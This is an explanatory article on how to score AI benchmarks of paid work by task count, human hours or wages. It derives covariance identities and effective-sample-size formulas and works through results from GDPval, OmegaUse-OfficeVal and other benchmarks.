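# Measuring AI Task Performance by Human Hours or by Wages

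## What is counted: tasks, hours and dollars

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for deciding whether an AI system has done each one. Many older benchmarks resemble school exams, but newer ones increasingly use work that people do for pay, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment, animating a pair of earbuds or speeding up a piece of trading software. Counting every question equally seldom matters much on an exam. But one paid task may take a professional half an hour and another two weeks, and an hour of one professional's time can cost several times as much as an hour of another's. Anyone who turns the results into a single number therefore has to decide whether to count tasks, hours or dollars.

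The simplest score is unweighted: the share of tasks that the system completes. The time-weighted score is the completed tasks' share of the total human hours in the task set. The wage-weighted score is the same share measured in dollars of wages instead of hours. The three scores can differ even on a made-up set of three tasks.

| Task | Human completion time | Hourly rate | Task price |
|---|---|---|---|
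| Cleaning up a spreadsheet | 10 hours | $20 | $200 |
| Reviewing a contract | 2 hours | $150 | $300 |
| Proofreading a leaflet | 1 hour | $30 | $30 |
| Whole set | 13 hours | | $530 |

Suppose an AI system completes the contract review and fails the other two tasks. It scores 33% by tasks (1 of 3), 15% by hours (2 of 13) and 57% by dollars ($300 of $530). If it had completed only the spreadsheet, it would have scored 33% by tasks, 77% by hours and 38% by dollars.

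The last three columns of the table hang together by a simple relation:

task price = human completion time × hourly rate

The time-weighted and wage-weighted scores can differ only when hourly rates differ between tasks. If every task had the same rate, the rate would multiply both the completed hours and the total hours and cancel out. At a flat $40 an hour, the contract review is worth $80 out of $520, or 15%, the same as its share of the hours.

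Hours and dollars give very different measures of task size in real benchmarks. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organization Epoch AI, compares the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects took people 29 hours on average, with APEX-Agents, whose tasks for bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers take about two hours. Measured in hours, the average freelance project is about 15 times the size of the average professional task. But clients paid about $600 on average for the freelance projects, and two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more.

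### When a task counts as completed

All three scores depend on first deciding whether the AI succeeded at each task. Most benchmarks of paid work decide this by comparing the AI's output with a human professional's work or standards. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), people from the relevant occupation ranked unlabeled deliverables from the AI and a professional. The two can tie, so someone has to decide whether a tie counts as a success. Brand and Burnham lean towards counting it, since on some tasks there may be little room to improve on the human's work. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's output as the commissioned job.

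Other benchmarks break the job into a checklist. In *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the freelance marketplace Upwork, experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked the AI's work pass or fail on each. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 office tasks from the Chinese company Baidu, uses checklists written as code. A file gets zero if it fails any basic usability check, such as whether it opens, and otherwise gets partial credit.

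Partial credit matters more once tasks have different weights. A system that completes half of the ten-hour spreadsheet earns five hours of credit under a fractional rule and none under pass or fail. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose pass or fail for *Joules-to-GDP*, a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. An output that is judged worse than the expert's earns zero dollars, even if a client could have used some of it.

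Wage weighting also increases the effect of wrong verdicts on heavily weighted tasks. Expert graders in Patwardhan and colleagues' study agreed with one another only 71% of the time. In the toy set, one wrong verdict on the contract review moves the wage-weighted score by 57 percentage points, and one on the leaflet moves it by 6. Either mistake moves the unweighted score by 33 points.

### Where the hours come from

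Human completion time is the number of hours a qualified person needs to finish a task without AI. The most direct way to measure it is to pay people to do the task and time them. Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 junior office workers, gave each task to at least two of them, added another when the times were far apart, and averaged the two shortest valid times. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organization METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. They estimated the hours themselves for 21 tasks that had no timed attempt they could use.

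The time a task takes depends heavily on who does it. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. Both groups were qualified in the ordinary sense, but the maintainers already knew the project. The time also depends on whether the person uses AI. The data that Zeinali and colleagues use include times for experts working alone and with AI, and under their weighting the assisted experts needed about 23% less time. A benchmark that mixed the two kinds of times would understate the length of some tasks relative to others.

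Timing people for days is expensive, so many benchmarks use self-reported times instead. The professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks reported how long the work takes, and reviewers from the same occupation checked the figures. The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index reported hours for projects they had already finished. Brand and Burnham note that these hours correlate well with what the freelancers earned, and take this as a sign that the hours are somewhat realistic. This is reasonable evidence, but a freelancer who has forgotten the hours may well estimate them from the fee, which would also produce a correlation.

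### Where the dollars come from

A market price is what a client paid for the task. Yi and colleagues have 322 of these, each from an Upwork job with a verified payment. They excluded jobs billed by the hour, where the scope is less clear, and kept only fixed-price ones. A fixed price does not show how long the freelancer worked, so weighting these jobs by hours as well, or calculating an hourly rate, requires separate data on hours. Mazeika and colleagues have both the cost and the time for each project because they asked the professional who did it. They did not adjust the costs for inflation, so their figures are probably a little low.

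Such prices are hard to find. Zhou and colleagues had usable prices for only about a fifth of their tasks, from office workers who had outsourced similar jobs online. For the rest, three experts each guessed what the job would fetch. If the lowest or highest guess was at least twice as far from the middle one as the other was, they dropped it and averaged the remaining two. Guesses of $4, $5 and $9, for example, give a price of $4.50. The result approximates a market price that no client actually paid.

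The other common method is to impute a price by multiplying human completion time by the occupation's hourly wage. Patwardhan and colleagues use the median wage from US government statistics, and Zeinali and colleagues follow them. A five-hour task in an occupation with a median wage of $40 is priced at $200, whether it is routine or exceptionally hard for that occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates what their own experts, whose experience averaged 14 years, would charge.

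Imputed prices use the same hourly rate for every task in an occupation, so the time-weighted and wage-weighted scores within an occupation are always equal, and any gap between them comes from differences between occupations. Market prices can also produce a gap within an occupation, because one client may pay a designer $15 an hour and another $90. An error in a task's hours also causes an error in its imputed price, but doesn't affect its market price.

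Both sorts of price measure roughly what it costs to have a person do the job, not what the work was worth to the person who wanted it. A $200 spreadsheet might settle a million-dollar decision or go unread. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn against equating pay or working hours with economic return in *Work Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work.

### Weights and scales

So far hours and dollars have served as weights that set how much each task counts in a share. They can also serve as a scale that orders tasks from short to long or from cheap to expensive. The result is then the point on the scale up to which the system tends to succeed. A time horizon is the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A price horizon is the task price at which the predicted success rate equals that level.

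| | As a weight | As a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Time-weighted score of Zhou and colleagues | Time horizon of Kwa and colleagues |
| Dollars | "Dollars earned" of Mazeika and colleagues | Price horizon (no established measure) |

"Dollars earned" is the total price of the projects an AI system completes. Dividing it by $143,991, the total price of all the projects, gives a wage-weighted score.

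Hours used as a scale are easily confused with hours used as weights, because both are stated in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization keeps its current results, has an example that separates the two. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. That is right for a scale, and solving all of them shows nothing about tasks longer than an hour. If hours were weights, the same problems would count for a thousand hours and outweigh a hundred eight-hour projects in the same set. METR's method gives long tasks no extra weight for their length. Kwa and colleagues weight tasks by how many similar ones the set contains, so that a large family of near-duplicates does not dominate.

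A scale also requires more of the data than a weighted score does, because a threshold is meaningful only if success falls off as the quantity rises. Suppose the system from the toy example now completes the leaflet and the contract review but still fails the spreadsheet. In order of hours, it succeeds at one, succeeds at two and fails at ten, so its limit lies somewhere between two and ten hours. In order of price, it succeeds at $30, fails at $200 and succeeds at $300, so there is no sensible place to draw the line. A weighted score can be calculated whatever the weights, and here it is 23% of the hours and 62% of the dollars. Kwa and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both found that AI systems do worse on tasks that take people longer, which is good evidence that success falls off as hours rise.

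Timing errors also affect the two measures differently. If the timed workers were uniformly slow, so that every human completion time in a set is twice what it should be, the time horizon doubles but the time-weighted score does not change, because the factor cancels. Uneven errors distort the score, as when some tasks are timed on newcomers and others on experienced workers.

The word "weighted" can also mislead because benchmarks apply weights at two levels. Xu and colleagues point out that some benchmarks weight the criteria within a task, so that a wrong total lowers the score more than an ugly font does, while others weight whole tasks against one another. Only weights on whole tasks turn a count of tasks into a share of hours or dollars. Xu and colleagues ask anyone who reports a weighted score to state where the weights come from, whether they apply to criteria or whole tasks, and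 how the total is normalized.

### Value in the choice of tasks

A benchmark can use dollars to choose its tasks without using them in its headline score. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they took the five mostly digital occupations with the largest wage bill, which is the total hours worked in an occupation times the hourly rate. They then gathered a similar number of tasks for each occupation and reported a win rate that counts every task equally. A 50% result therefore means 50% of the tasks, which could account for well over or well under 50% of the dollars.

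A large wage bill also doesn't imply high pay, since an occupation can have one by employing many people at modest wages. APEX-Agents is the clearer case of sampling from expensive work, because all its tasks, according to Brand and Burnham, come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

Value can enter through both the credit given for each task and the weights used to average across occupations, which risks counting it twice. Zeinali and colleagues take the 220 public GDPval tasks, credit each success with its imputed price, and average across occupations. Their weights combine each sector's share of GDP with each occupation's share of employment within its sector. They leave wages out of the occupation weights because every task's price already includes the median wage, and also weighting by the wage bill would give well-paid occupations extra influence.

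Hours can shape the choice of tasks in the same way. Zhou and colleagues narrowed 1,715 proposed office tasks to 100, and one requirement was that at least two of three senior experts found the task long and demanding enough. Yi and colleagues instead kept to simple, well-defined jobs. Weighting by hours or dollars can change how much each selected task counts, but the quick office chores missing from the first set and the sprawling projects missing from the second have zero weight under any scheme.

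## Computing the three scores and explaining why they differ

To compute the three scores, record three numbers for each task: the AI system's success s, the human completion time h in hours and the hourly rate w. Under pass or fail, s is 1 or 0. Under partial credit it can be anything in between. If the benchmark has a market price instead of a wage, w is the price divided by h. Then:

1. Add up s over all the tasks. The total is the credit in tasks.
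2. Multiply each s by h and add up the results. The total is the credit in hours.
3. Multiply each s by h × w, which is the task price, and add up the results. The total is the credit in dollars.
4. Divide each total by what a perfect system would get: the number of tasks n, the total hours or the total dollars.

Writing Σ for a sum over all tasks, the formulas are:

unweighted score: U = Σs / n

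time-weighted score: T = Σhs / Σh

wage-weighted score: W = Σhws / Σhw

Without the division in step 4, the totals are in tasks, hours and dollars, so they can't be compared with one another, although they still rank systems correctly within each column. All three scores also have to use the same tasks, so any task without a price has to be left out of U and T as well. Otherwise, part of the gap between the scores will come from the missing tasks.

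### Why the scores differ

T weights each task by its hours, and W weights it by its hours times its rate. W therefore gives more weight than T to tasks with above-average rates, and it is higher than T if the system does better on those tasks than on the rest.

Covariance makes this exact. To get the covariance of two quantities, multiply their deviations from their averages and then average the products. It is positive if the two tend to be high together. Here each task has to count in proportion to its hours, so all the averages are hour-weighted. The hour-weighted mean of s is just T. Call the hour-weighted mean of the rates m, so that m = Σhw / Σh. Then:

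hour-weighted covariance of w and s = Σh(w − m)(s − T) / Σh

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms gives:

hour-weighted covariance of w and s = Σhws / Σh − mT

Now divide both sides by m. The first term on the right becomes Σhws / Σhw, which is W, and the second becomes T. So:

W − T = (hour-weighted covariance of w and s) / m

This holds exactly for any set of tasks, with or without partial credit. In the toy set from the previous section, the system completed only the contract review, which takes two hours at $150 an hour. The mean rate m is $530 / 13, or $40.77. The covariance is $300 / 13 minus $40.77 × 2/13, or about $16.80. Dividing that by m gives 0.41, the 41-point gap between 15% of the hours and 57% of the dollars.

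The same steps work for the gap between T and U. Each task now counts once, and hours take the place of rates:

T − U = (covariance of h and s) / (mean of h)

In the toy set this gap is −18 points, because the one task the system completed takes a person two hours, while the average task takes 4.3. The two gaps add up to W − U, so the change from counting tasks to counting dollars splits into a part due to task length and a part due to hourly rates.

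The ratios of the scores are easier to picture than their differences. T/U is the average length of the tasks the system gets credit for, divided by the average length of all tasks. W/T is the average hourly wage for the hours it gets credit for, divided by the average hourly wage for all hours.

Economists have long used both identities. The statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz published the idea behind the formula for W − T in 1923, to explain why two common price indices disagree. Stuvel (1989) writes out the weighted covariance in *Von Bortkiewicz Formulae*. In *Price Indices on the Basis of Unit Values*, von der Lippe states the general theorem, which compares two averages of the same quantity under different weights. The formula for W − T is the case where the quantity is success and the weights are hours and dollars. The formula for T − U matches a method for splitting up an industry's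 productivity. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, describe it as the unweighted average over firms plus the covariance between productivity and market share. Here, tasks replace firms, and a task's share of the hours replaces market share.

If the system is equally good at low-paid and high-paid work, the covariance is zero and W equals T, however unequal the rates are. The identity doesn't explain why performance varies with pay. A system may do well on lawyers' tasks because they consist of text, not because they are highly paid.

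### How large the gap can be

A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. For pass/fail tasks the standard deviation of s is easy to find: s² equals s when s is 0 or 1, so the hour-weighted variance of s is T − T², or T(1 − T). Dividing by m as before gives a limit on the size of the gap in either direction:

|W − T| ≤ CV × √(T(1 − T))

CV, the coefficient of variation of the rates, is their hour-weighted standard deviation divided by m. Partial credit reduces the variance of s, so the limit still holds but is looser.

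Suppose the standard deviation of the hourly rates is half their mean, so CV is 0.5, and a system's time-weighted score is 20%. Then √(0.2 × 0.8) is 0.4, and the wage-weighted score can differ from the time-weighted score by at most 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 points, so it could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If the time-weighted score is 2%, the two can differ by at most 7 points.

CV depends only on the tasks, so a benchmark's designers can calculate it before they test any AI system. The square root is never more than 0.5, so if CV is 0.1, choosing dollars over hours can move a score by at most 5 points, and it may not be worth collecting prices. If CV is 1, the choice could matter a great deal, depending on the correlation between rates and success. The actual gap equals the limit multiplied by that correlation. In the toy set the limit is 41.3 points and the gap is 41.2, because the system completed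 the one well-paid task and failed two badly paid ones. The correlation is rarely this strong in real task sets.

The same limit applies to T − U if we use the coefficient of variation of the hours and replace T with U under the square root.

### A benchmark with all three scores

The three scores can be compared on OmegaUse-OfficeVal, a set of 100 office tasks that Baidu released in July 2026, because Zhou and colleagues publish all three totals for five Chinese models and a human baseline. The tasks involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, and are the sort a manager might give an assistant or intern. They take people 2.32 hours on average, with a median of 2.03 and a maximum of 8.35. The average price per task is $6.86 and the median is $5.11. The average pay is therefore $2.95 an hour, which has to be read against Chinese pay levels.

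The timed workers had a financial incentive to work quickly. Each day, among those whose work met the quality standard, the top-ranked quarter earned 1.5 times the base salary and the next quarter earned 1.25 times. A senior expert checked every file and sent back the ones that fell short, and the recorded times include the revisions. If the slower of the first two workers took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster, a third worker did the task. The prices are less certain because roughly four-fifths of the tasks had no known price, so the experts guessed based on the occupation, the complexity of the task and typical pay.

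The success score for each task is the total points divided by the maximum, and it can't fall below zero. An average checklist has about 20 items besides the usability checks. Simple requirements earn 1 point, medium ones 3 and difficult ones 5, and damage such as a broken layout subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points.

Zhou and colleagues leave out step 4, so their table gives totals in three different units. GLM-5.2's totals, for instance, are 17.91 tasks, 30.13 hours and $93.51, which look like a steep rise if the units are ignored. Dividing the totals by 100 tasks, 232.4 hours and $685.60 respectively normalizes them. Zhou and colleagues call the last column the price-weighted score.

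| | Published totals | Unweighted | Time-weighted | Wage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 27.79 tasks, 54.45 hours, $144.61 | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 tasks, 30.13 hours, $93.51 | 17.9% (1st) | 13.0% (4th) | 13.6% (3rd) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 tasks, 34.73 hours, $106.50 | 17.5% (2nd) | 14.9% (1st) | 15.5% (1st) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 tasks, 31.29 hours, $95.96 | 17.0% (3rd) | 13.5% (2nd) | 14.0% (2nd) |
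| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 tasks, 27.14 hours, $79.33 | 14.5% (4th) | 11.7% (5th) | 11.6% (4th) |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 tasks, 30.81 hours, $76.97 | 13.8% (5th) | 13.3% (3rd) | 11.2% (5th) |

GLM-5.2 ranks first by tasks, fourth by hours and third by dollars. Qwen3.7-Plus ranks first by both hours and dollars. MiniMax M3 ranks last by tasks and dollars but third by hours.

The human row comes from the same workers whose times define the 232.4 hours, and for each task Zhou and colleagues took the best-scoring submission. A senior expert had accepted all of these submissions, yet the workers get credit for only 54 of the 232 hours under the automatic checks, and 29% of these submissions score zero. Either the experts were lenient or the checks are very strict, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the experts couldn't verify every detail. In either case, Qwen3.7-Plus's 14.9% doesn't mean that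 it can do 15% of the work these people did. Relative to the human baseline, it scores 63% by tasks, 64% by hours and 74% by dollars, though these figures still compare a model with the best of two or more people.

The two identities show where the changes in the ranking come from. Here are the gaps in percentage points:

| | Effect of task length (T − U) | Effect of hourly rates (W − T) |
|---|---|---|
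| Human baseline | −4.4 | −2.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | −2.6 | +0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Every number in the middle column is negative, which means that scores fall as task hours rise. Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by task length shows a decline for people too, though they call it especially pronounced for the models. In the totals, only three of the five models decline more than people do. Weighting by hours instead of counting tasks equally lowers the human score by 16% of its value, compared with 28% for GLM-5.2, 21% for Kimi K2.6, 19% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 15% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 4% for MiniMax M3.

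GLM-5.2 loses its lead because the tasks it gets credit for are shorter. They average 1.68 hours, against 1.98 for Qwen3.7-Plus and 2.23 for MiniMax M3. MiniMax M3 also ran much longer, averaging 2.3 hours per task, while no other model averaged much more than half an hour. The extra time might explain why it still does well on long tasks, though running times also depend on how quickly each company's servers respond.

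Hourly rates mainly affect MiniMax M3's score. The hours it gets credit for are worth $2.50 each on average, compared with $2.95 for the whole set, and this difference moves it from third back to last. For the other four models, rates change the score by less than a point.

### How much of the reordering could be chance

GLM-5.2 leads Qwen3.7-Plus by 0.40 of one task, so it would have lost that lead if a single file that earned it 40% had failed to open. The middle of the ranking by hours could change just as easily. Second, third and fourth place are within 1.16 hours of one another, so a 14-point improvement on the longest task alone could move GLM-5.2 from fourth to second.

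Zhou and colleagues' table has no confidence intervals, but we can roughly estimate how wide they would be. A single model's score is quite uncertain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets half of 164 coding questions right, whose score has a standard error of 4 points. Some of that uncertainty comes from whether the questions drawn happen to be easy or hard, and this part largely cancels when two models answer the same questions and we compare their scores question by question. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark that also has 100 tasks and scores from 0 to 1, therefore gives each model an interval for the choice of tasks but uses paired tests to rank models.

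A paired test of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus uses the standard deviation of their score differences across the 100 tasks. The standard error of the average difference is one-tenth of that. GLM-5.2's lead of 0.40 points is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, so the standard deviation would have to be about 2 points or less. The two models would then need nearly identical scores on almost every task. They clearly don't have them, since GLM-5.2 does best on engineering tasks and Qwen3.7-Plus on business operations, so GLM-5.2's first place could easily be luck.

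*TraceDance* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It ranks nine models, including three of these five, on 107 small benchmarks that it builds from records of real AI use. It then recalculates the ranking 5,000 times, each time drawing 107 benchmarks at random from the set, with repeats allowed. Gaps of 3.7 and 4.2 points are significant, with margins of roughly 2.5 points either way, but a gap of 0.7 points between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 is not. The margins for single office tasks are probably wider, because each small benchmark already averages over several attempts.

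When tasks are weighted by hours, the scores of all five models in OmegaUse-OfficeVal fall within 3.3 points, and adjacent models differ by at most 1.5 points. Weighting also makes a score less precise because it reduces the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same precision). The order by hours is therefore mostly unresolved. Qwen3.7-Plus may well be the best model by both hours and dollars, but its two first places are not independent evidence, because both scores use the same outputs and longer tasks tend to cost more.

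The change in the gap between two models is easier to measure than the gap itself, because both sets of weights apply to the same outputs and much of the random variation cancels. GLM-5.2 is 4.1 points ahead of MiniMax M3 by tasks and 0.3 points behind by hours, a shift of 4.4 points. If the differences between the models vary about as much on long tasks as on short ones, the standard error of such a shift is roughly the coefficient of variation of the hours, times the standard deviation of the differences, divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks. The published mean and median suggest a coefficient of variation of about 0.55 if the hours follow a log-normal distribution. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the standard error is 0.55 × 25 / 10, or about 1.4 points.

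On that estimate, MiniMax M3's gain on GLM-5.2 is about three standard errors and is probably real, even after allowing for its being the largest of ten such shifts. Qwen3.7-Plus's gain of 2.4 points on GLM-5.2 is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. MiniMax M3's gain is the best-supported finding in the table, although the model comes last when scored by tasks. A model can be weak overall and still hold up unusually well on long tasks.

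Anyone with the score for each task can replace these guesses by resampling the tasks, as *TraceDance* does, and recalculating the three scores each time to find the range of ranks for each model. The resampling should keep each task's hours, rate and results for all the models together. The mix of tasks can matter more than the wording of the prompt. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that results on the exam benchmark MMLU vary more between subjects than between different wordings of the prompt. Adding tasks helps, but even the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, are too few to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among its top ten models, according to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026).

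### Whether the weights reveal economic importance

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their table that a model can have the best average score without doing best on the economically important tasks. This is true in general and follows from the identities, because two models with similar unweighted scores can have quite different covariances with hours or rates. The conclusion is less well supported for GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus specifically, even if we ignore chance.

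One problem is that pay explains almost none of the reversal. Qwen3.7-Plus goes from 0.4 points behind to 2.0 points ahead when we count hours instead of tasks. Adding the hourly rates reduces its lead slightly, to 1.9 points. The ranking reverses because Qwen3.7-Plus does relatively better on longer tasks, which we could have learned without the hourly rates.

Partial credit is a bigger problem. A model can get a high wage-weighted score without finishing any expensive task, by earning a small fraction of the credit on many. Qwen3.7-Plus seems to do something like this. It has the fewest zeros of the five models, at 38% of tasks, and the most scores between 0 and 50. GLM-5.2 has the most scores above 50, at 14% of tasks. A client may not pay a third of the price for a third of a presentation, and might prefer the model that more often completes most of the job. Recalculating the totals with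 credit only for scores above some threshold would test the effect of partial credit, and GLM-5.2 might then lead by dollars too.

The prices are also weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues say that the known prices reflect how important the task seemed to the user or what the user would pay, but most of the prices are expert guesses based partly on typical pay, which is a poor measure of importance. A stronger test of the claim would show which model produces files that a client would accept on the most expensive of the tasks with known prices. The set has only about 20 such tasks, so this test would need a larger benchmark.

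## Checking which tasks decide the score

A bigger benchmark makes a weighted score more reliable only if many of its tasks carry a fair share of the weight. If ten tasks out of a thousand hold nearly all the hours, the time-weighted score is about as precise as a score on ten tasks. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same precision, measures this:

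effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

Here n is the number of tasks and CV is the standard deviation of the weights (hours or task prices) divided by their mean. (In the limit on W − T in the previous section, CV described the hourly rates instead.)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the results are independent and each has variance σ², an unweighted average of m results has variance σ²/m. An average of n results with weights v has variance σ²Σv² / (Σv)². The two variances match when m equals (Σv)² / Σv². This equals n / (1 + CV²) and is easier to calculate from a list of weights. Survey statisticians, who often weight respondents unequally, call 1 + CV² Kish's design effect. *weightflow* (2026), a software package for weighting survey data, uses it to measure the precision lost to unequal weights.

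The tasks in the toy set take 10, 2 and 1 hours, so the effective sample size by hours is 13² / (10² + 2² + 1²), or 1.6 tasks. By dollars it is 530² / (200² + 300² + 30²), or 2.1 tasks. The dollar figure is slightly higher here because the longest task has the lowest hourly wage.

### How GDPval chooses and prices its tasks

OpenAI's GDPval is a good example to work through because Patwardhan and colleagues publish the mean, standard deviation, quartiles and maximum of both hours and prices. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, and the public subset has 220, five for each occupation.

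The occupations are the mostly digital ones with the largest wage bills in nine big sectors. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated each occupation's wage bill by multiplying its employment by its mean annual salary, or by its mean hourly wage times 2,080 hours where only hourly pay was available. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. The AI model GPT-4o classified tasks as digital or not, and an occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on tasks that are relevant, important and frequent. Workers in the chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

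After that, the wage bill is not used. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges $1.8 billion, but each occupation supplies the same number of tasks. Zeinali and colleagues point out that counting the public tasks equally therefore reflects how OpenAI sampled them, not the economic size of the sectors.

The prices, imputed from each task's estimated hours and the occupation's median wage, don't affect the headline win rate either. For each of the 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per model and had three experts compare each output with the professional's. Each task therefore gets nine comparisons per model, whether it takes half an hour or 100 hours, and the win rate weights them all equally. They use the hours and prices to estimate how much time and money a model could save, and they also use the hours to break down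 win rates by task length. They don't explain why they count tasks equally, but a more precise estimate of the win rate would be a good reason.

### How many tasks GDPval has after weighting

| | Full set, hours | Full set, dollars | Public subset, hours | Public subset, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 1,320 | 220 | 220 |
| Mean | 8.63 | $391.44 | 9.49 | $398.46 |
| Standard deviation | 24.70 | $1,296.67 | 13.75 | $599.45 |
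| Design effect (1 + CV²) | 9.2 | 12.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Effective sample size | 144 | 110 | 71 | 67 |
| Largest task | 605 | $32,028.70 | 100 | $4,114.20 |
| Largest task's share | 5.3% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 4.7% |

When the full set of 1,320 tasks is weighted by hours, the coefficient of variation is 24.70 / 8.63, or 2.86. Its square is 8.19, so the effective number of tasks is 1,320 / (1 + 8.19), or about 144. The tasks total 1,320 × 8.63, or about 11,392 hours, and the longest task makes up 5.3% of that.

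The full set has six times as many tasks as the public subset but only about twice the effective sample size by hours, because it also contains more extreme tasks. The 605-hour task alone accounts for about 40% of Σv². Removing it would raise the effective sample size by hours from 144 to about 216. This task is probably also the most expensive, since dividing the highest price by 605 hours gives $52.94 an hour, a plausible median wage. If so, removing it would also raise the effective sample size by dollars from 110 to about 168.

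The quartiles also show how concentrated the hours are. A quarter of the tasks in the full set take 2 hours or less, the next quarter at most 4 and the next at most 8. With 330 tasks in each quarter, those three quarters total at most 330 × (2 + 4 + 8), or 4,620 hours, so the longest quarter accounts for at least 59% of the hours. By the same reasoning, the most expensive quarter accounts for at least 63% of the dollars.

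For a pass/fail score of 50% on the public subset, the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 points if tasks count equally, 11.6 if they are weighted by hours and 11.9 if they are weighted by dollars. No agreed threshold defines when weights are too uneven. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which reweights test questions to compare language models fairly, flags any comparison whose effective sample size is less than half the actual one. Only 5 of its 120 comparisons fall below that threshold. GDPval would fall well below it when weighted by hours, with an effective sample size that is 32% of the actual one for the public subset and 11% for the full set.

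In their analysis of time savings, Patwardhan and colleagues put the public subset's average task at 404 minutes (6.7 hours) instead of 9.49 hours, and its average price at $361 instead of $398. They don't explain the difference. If the lower averages come from smaller estimates for a few very long tasks, the effective sample size would be larger than 71.

A few fields of work can also account for much of the weight in a score. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. The 33 tasks in finance and software engineering account for 72% of both the hours and the dollars. *AlphaEval* estimates the value an agent delivers by multiplying its average score in each field by the field's total price. Tasks within a field therefore count equally, and under this weighting the 94 tasks are equivalent to about 48 equally weighted tasks.

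This affects one of the paper's findings. The coding agent Codex, running Claude Opus 4.6, has a higher average score than Claude Code running Gemini 3 Pro (53.5 against 50.8), but delivers slightly less value. At the midpoints of the published ranges, the gap in value is $3,500, or 1.8% of the total. With 48 effective tasks, that gap is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the score differences between the two agents is about 6 points or less. But the core procurement tasks are pass or fail, so the agents' scores differ by 100 points on any task where one passes and the other fails, and the reversal could easily be due to chance.

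### Why hours and imputed prices favor the same tasks

In GDPval's full set, weighting tasks by hours divides the effective sample size by 9.2, and switching from hours to dollars divides it by only a further 1.3. In the public subset, the two factors are 3.1 and 1.05. Most of the spread in prices comes from the hours, because median wages vary much less than task lengths. The longest task in the full set is 2,420 times as long as the shortest, while few occupations' median wages differ by more than a factor of five or so.

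The same long tasks therefore dominate both scores, and the two should usually be fairly close. They can still differ if success is correlated with pay, as the covariance formula shows. But when a task's price depends mostly on the hours it takes, agreement between the two scores is only weak confirmation.

Market prices, whether actual or estimated, can diverge further from hours. OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the Baidu benchmark from the previous section, mostly uses estimates. If its hours and prices are log-normally distributed, its published means and medians imply an effective sample size of about 77 tasks out of 100 when weighted by hours and 55 when weighted by dollars. Weighting by hours reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 1.3, and switching to dollars reduces it by another 1.4, so pay rates matter about as much as task length. Anyone using market prices should therefore list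 the heaviest tasks by hours and by dollars separately, because a two-hour job can largely determine a wage-weighted score without being among the longest tasks.

### Success falls as tasks get longer

Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates are highest for tasks of up to two hours and decline steadily as tasks get longer, so weighting tasks by time would lower the overall win rate. If a model won 60% of the shorter half of the public tasks and 35% of the longer half, its unweighted win rate would be 47.5%. That is about the same as the 47.6% (counting ties) of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in their 2025 tests. The published quartiles imply that the shorter half accounts for at most 19% of the hours, so the model's time-weighted win rate would be at most about 40%.

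This decline also makes the effective sample size less exact. According to *balance* (2023), a software package for correcting biased samples, Kish's formula assumes that the weights and the outcome are uncorrelated, but in GDPval they clearly are correlated. For a time-weighted score T, replacing σ²Σv² with Σv²(s − T)², which uses each task's actual result s, gives a more accurate variance.

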